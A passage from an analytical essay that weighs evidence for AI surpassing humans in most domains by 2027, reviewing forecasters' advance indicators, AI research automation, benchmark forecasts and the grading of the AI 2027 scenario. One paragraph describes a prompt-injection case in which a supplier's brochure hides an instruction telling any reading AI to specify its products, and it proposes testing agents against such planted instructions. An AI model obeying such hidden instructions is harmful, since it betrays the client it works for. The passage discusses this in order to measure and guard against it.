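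Wages are even harder to interpret. When AI does part of a job cheaply, the people who do the rest can become more valuable. If agents could draw up each plan in a day, an architect who could tell which plans were good might earn more than she does now. Rising pay for architects would be consistent with very capable AI, though it would also suggest that AI couldn't yet judge the plans. Competition should push pay towards the cost of running agents only once they can do the whole job.

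### When does slow adoption stop being an excuse?

The effects should appear first at AI companies, which own the models, understand them and can use them without asking anyone. Slow adoption could hardly explain a lack of effects there. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it could also rise because chips are expensive. A rise would be better evidence if the number of researchers needed for a given experiment also fell. If an AI company still depended on hundreds of engineers two years after announcing a system as good as any engineer, that would be a reason to doubt the announcement.

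The effects should appear next in freelance work. A client who needs a logo can try an agent on the next job without dismissing anyone, so prices and commissions could fall within months of agents becoming good enough. Among ordinary employees, the effects should begin in occupations where AI can already do most of the tasks reliably. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of each job Claude could do, based on the tasks people use it for, its success rate, and each task's importance within the job. By that estimate, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. If their employment hardly changed over several years, slow adoption would be a poor explanation, because the work is already done on a computer and few laws protect it.

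In professions with licences, long contracts and worried insurers, a delay of five or even ten years is plausible. But competition limits the delay, because new firms have no old habits to change. Suppose three architects set up a practice in 2028 with 200 AI agents. If the agents were as good as architects, the practice could charge much less for the same work, and the three partners could sign the plans. By the early 2030s there should be many such practices, and established practices should be losing clients to them.

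## Which signs did forecasters name in advance, and which have appeared?

People judging the claim today can't wait until the 2030s to see which architecture practices have survived, but some forecasters wrote down earlier signs they expected if AI was about to surpass people. Such lists are useful because both sides tend to change their standards once they know the result. A sceptic may say for years that AI can't solve an open problem in mathematics, then decide, when it does, that mathematics was never the hard part. A believer may predict that agents will design whole buildings by 2026, then later say that the prediction covered only floor plans.

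Even careful people can mislead themselves by choosing the signs afterwards. Suppose 50 notable things could happen in a year, and each has a 20% chance of happening even if AI will not soon surpass humans in most domains. About ten will happen anyway. A believer can list those ten and a sceptic the other 40, and both lists will be accurate. A list written in advance prevents this, because readers can count the signs that failed to appear as well as those that did. Forecasters can also estimate how likely each sign would be if they were wrong, before hindsight makes it look inevitable.

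### Newman's signs of a fast path

In early 2025, Steve Newman compared his slow and fast scenarios in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* and listed the signs that should tell them apart. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. That is a higher bar than the moderate version of the claim, because it includes physical work. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. With 2026 almost over, they stand roughly as follows:

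| Sign | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Appeared | METR's estimate for Anthropic, though its size and cause are in dispute |
| Reasoning keeps improving, up to superhuman scores on very hard tests | Appeared | Results in mathematics |
| The same training works on tasks without clear answers | Partly appeared | Strong results in persuasion, weak ones in design |
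| AI does jobs that don't fit in a chat window | Partly appeared | Agents complete about a sixth of freelance projects |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes | Partly appeared | Agents still fail too often at short tasks |
| AI resists trickery | Not measurable from the main work benchmarks | They give agents honest briefs |
| Agents come into wide use | Partly appeared | 40% of large firms are expanding their use |
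| People give AI longer and longer tasks | Appeared inside AI companies | OpenAI's data on its own research |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Partly appeared | 22% of American firms use AI |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once | Partly appeared | Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's trend, but the role of its size is unclear |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Appeared | Computing power grew about as fast as *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 |
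| AI learns continuously | Not seen | Agents keep notes, but no test shows that they improve with experience |
| Researchers make a major breakthrough every year | Not measurable | Companies keep their methods secret |

By continuous learning, Newman means both getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches and making progress on a hard problem after days of work. He separately hoped that AI would learn to use notes and to-do lists, and agents now do this routinely. An agent can write down that a client hates brown brick, but it is less clear that notes can give it the eye for proportion that an architect develops over 20 buildings. The Continual Learning Exam comes closest to testing this, but its makers haven't yet run the comparison that would show whether saved experience helps.

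Resistance to trickery matters because an agent working for an architect would read documents from strangers. A window supplier could hide an instruction in its brochure telling any AI that reads it to specify its own windows. An agent that ignored 99% of such instructions would still have a 63% chance of following at least one out of 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent could score 100% on the Remote Labor Index and still have this weakness. A useful test would be to plant false instructions in ordinary projects and compare how often agents and professionals fell for them.

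The verdict on tasks without clear answers is the most debatable, because AI's wins in persuasion came largely from volume and forecasting questions eventually do have clear answers. Newman's fast scenario also needed a way to use AI on "messy problems that can't be decoupled from their real-world context". He admitted he had no clear idea how anyone would find one so quickly.

Neither scenario fits the table well. In the slow one, tasks that take people more than a few hours remain especially difficult for AI, which no longer looks right for software. The fast one fits poorly because the signs that have fully appeared are mostly in AI research, mathematics and spending. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't clearly favor either scenario, because in the slow one, too, AI doubles the speed of researchers' work at some point before 2035.

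Even if every sign had appeared, that wouldn't have supported a forecast of AGI in 2027. Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028, even on the fast path, without several lucky breakthroughs.

### What AI researchers said would change their minds

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking what would show that AI was about to speed up its own development. They had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through contacts and recommendations, so the answers are better as a source of ideas than as a poll.

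Forecasters mentioned coding ability most often. One researcher was waiting for a 40-hour time horizon, which he thought might take another five doublings. At four months per doubling, that would be spring 2027. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, leaving at most 1.3 doublings. At the same pace, the best model would have passed 40 hours by about September 2026, but METR's measurements above 16 hours are too uncertain to confirm this.

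A professor wanted to see an AI write 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build models. This is mainly a test of reliability. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.99% of lines right would produce 10,000 perfect lines only 37% of the time. Benchmarks made of small bug fixes don't come close to testing reliability over that length.

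Another researcher would count it as a sign if AI made researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff already claim a slightly larger gain, but METR measured a far smaller speed-up at the company.

Several interviewees thought that carrying out experiments would be easier for AI than choosing them. One said they would be impressed by a model that could judge research ideas in a field whose papers it hadn't trained on. The evidence is mixed. METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste". Those results come from tasks with checkable outcomes, so they don't cover ideas whose value becomes clear only years later.

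One startup founder watches whether models become less uneven across domains. Of the milestones forecasters named, this is the closest to the claim that AI will surpass humans in most domains. He reasoned that a model with no weak areas could improve itself in every way that mattered, without getting stuck. Models are still uneven. GPT-6 Astra can score almost perfectly on unfamiliar games, but it met the standard on only 4.8% of its attempts at professional tax assignments.

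Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable systems for their own use. This has partly come true, since METR's estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts both depend on unreleased models. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to check the other signs just as those signs become most important.

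### RAND's triggers and points of dispute

Sarma and colleagues name two events that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of their RAND report, under human review, and the report partly concerns the progress of those models' developers. It is therefore reassuring that Newman and the interviewed researchers chose similar signs.

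Whether AI has passed the 50% trigger at Anthropic depends on what counts as "substantially" automated. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, which is about halfway to the trigger. It did at least large parts of the task in over 90% of the research, which is far above the trigger.

The software trigger doesn't specify a success rate. If a two-week project takes 80 hours and horizons double every four months from Mythos Preview's values, agents would complete half of such projects by about January 2027 and 80% by about October 2027. Anyone planning to use these triggers should settle both definitions now.

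The RAND review also sets out three disputes and the evidence that might resolve them:

- Some experts think that developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods, and others think it will take new ones. The most informative evidence would be whether training runs costing $10 billion or more produce models that handle truly new kinds of task. In early 2026, the review put the largest runs at between $100 million and $1 billion.
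- Experts also disagree about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. The share of AI research that AI does is the best evidence, but a rising share may only be keeping progress at its old pace.
- The third dispute is about how quickly very capable AI would change the economy. Today's adoption figures fit both sides, so it may remain open until much more capable systems exist.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating any of their signs as a "trip wire" that should automatically trigger a response. AI has passed remarkable thresholds before, such as professional examinations, without much change in policy. Their own account of the state of AI was also soon out of date. Early in 2026, they described models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, but by September the best score was 94%.

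### How the numerical forecasts did

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. He had made several of his own in August 2025 as a member of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where he was more optimistic about AI than most of the experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores an earlier survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its posts on X. The table combines results from both:

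| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% a year early |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
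| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey) | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems, end of 2025 | 1.1 (survey) | 1.13 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests, end of 2025 | 62% (survey) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (survey) | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% (survey) | 72.6% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. If OpenAI's proof about fluid flow holds up, AI did this less than two years after the survey. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

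The 421 people in the survey were a partial exception, since they got FrontierMath and RE-Bench nearly right. Their forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. They were unusually optimistic about AI's progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Sarma and colleagues report a similar difference between groups in a forecasting contest that ran from 2021 to 2023, where machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress on benchmarks.

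The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may also be a smaller error than it looks. An OpenAI audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the questions, so the forecast of 88% was above what an excellent programmer could expect to score honestly. Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions held scores down, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of them.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadline can make them look too low overall. A review in October 2026 can show that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, if AI has already passed it, but can't yet show that one was too high. Even if half of a group's forecasts will turn out too high and half too low, the only mistakes the review could find would be forecasts that were too low. This effect can't explain the FrontierMath result, since Todd had expected a score like 94% in about 2030, but it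 is a reason to score every forecast again in January.

Forecasts of small effects on GDP and employment were right, but people who expect AGI soon and people who think it is decades away mostly made this same prediction, so its accuracy doesn't help decide between the two views.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it gives numbers and dates. Its authors compare each prediction with events and estimate how fast the world is moving relative to the story. At a pace of 75%, for example, what takes a year in the story takes 16 months in reality.

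AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, including personal assistants that were unreliable and coding agents that worked increasingly on their own. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.

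By August 2026, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the questions, because *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* drops the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the two figures can't be compared to show how much progress sped up. The forecasters are also grading their own work, though they publish their misses. They reported that China's government hadn't, as far as they could tell, merged the country's AI projects, that AI companies' security was weaker than predicted, and that the survey they used showed no rise in public concern.

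Revenue was again higher than *AI 2027* projected. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

Forecasters have moved their dates for AGI both earlier and later. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, many people in AI came to expect AGI soon. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, opinion shifted toward later dates in the second half of 2025, then back toward earlier ones in early 2026.

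These judgements can be sensitive to timing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says its author had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by then. It didn't, and he concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. Mythos Preview passed eight hours by the following March.

In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. In August 2026, he and his colleagues moved theirs slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date for an "automated coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. But he guessed the inputs to all three methods, and he and his colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously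 chosen values that confirmed their views.

They also made clear that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed AI down and the date passed, that wouldn't count as a miss. Their new dates are therefore not directly comparable with forecasts that allow for such delays.

Even these forecasters are more cautious than Musk or Lin. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors gives only a 60% chance that an automated coder, an AI that fully automates programming, will exist by January 2030, even though programming is one of AI's strongest fields.

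### Do past underestimates support the claim?

Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before, which is some reason to think the end of 2027 is likelier than they expect, especially for mathematics and code. But applying the same correction to every forecast gives absurd results. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected a famous mathematics problem to take about 17 times as long as it apparently did. In 2023, respondents in the same series of surveys expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, about 24 years later. Dividing those 24 years by 17 would put the date in 2025, but machines did not reach that level by the end of that year.

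Todd offers a milder correction, based on the record of AI company leaders, who were only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Musk's prediction for the end of 2027, made 16 months ahead, would come true between that date and August 2030. The ratio may not hold, though, because forecasting the next model is much easier than forecasting everything digital.

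Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the survey as those who expected it later. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still think AGI is decades away because they doubt that the scores translate into real work, so a fast rise doesn't refute their view.

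There is very little evidence of how well forecasters predict progress on images, audio, video and work without an answer key. The closest test is OSWorld, in which agents use a computer through its screen. Measured in log-odds, OSWorld scores rose about 1.4 times as much in 2025 as forecasters in the survey expected. This suggests that forecasters can underestimate progress on visual work too, but it is only one question about simple tasks, some of which agents can complete through code.

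Of the survey's questions, the one about persuasion came closest to covering work that can't be checked against an answer key. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' official risk rating for persuasion from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI removed the category instead, so the question was never resolved. Revenue is broader evidence because customers pay for all kinds of work, but programming alone could make it grow very quickly.

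This gap would be easy to fill. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting contests on milestones six to 24 months away, and the end of 2027 is now well within that range. Forecasters could predict the best model's score on unseen types of visual puzzle, its share of the votes against professional novelists, and the share of its freelance projects that clients would accept. People who give the claim a 60% chance and people who give it 5% should both be willing to forecast each of these results.
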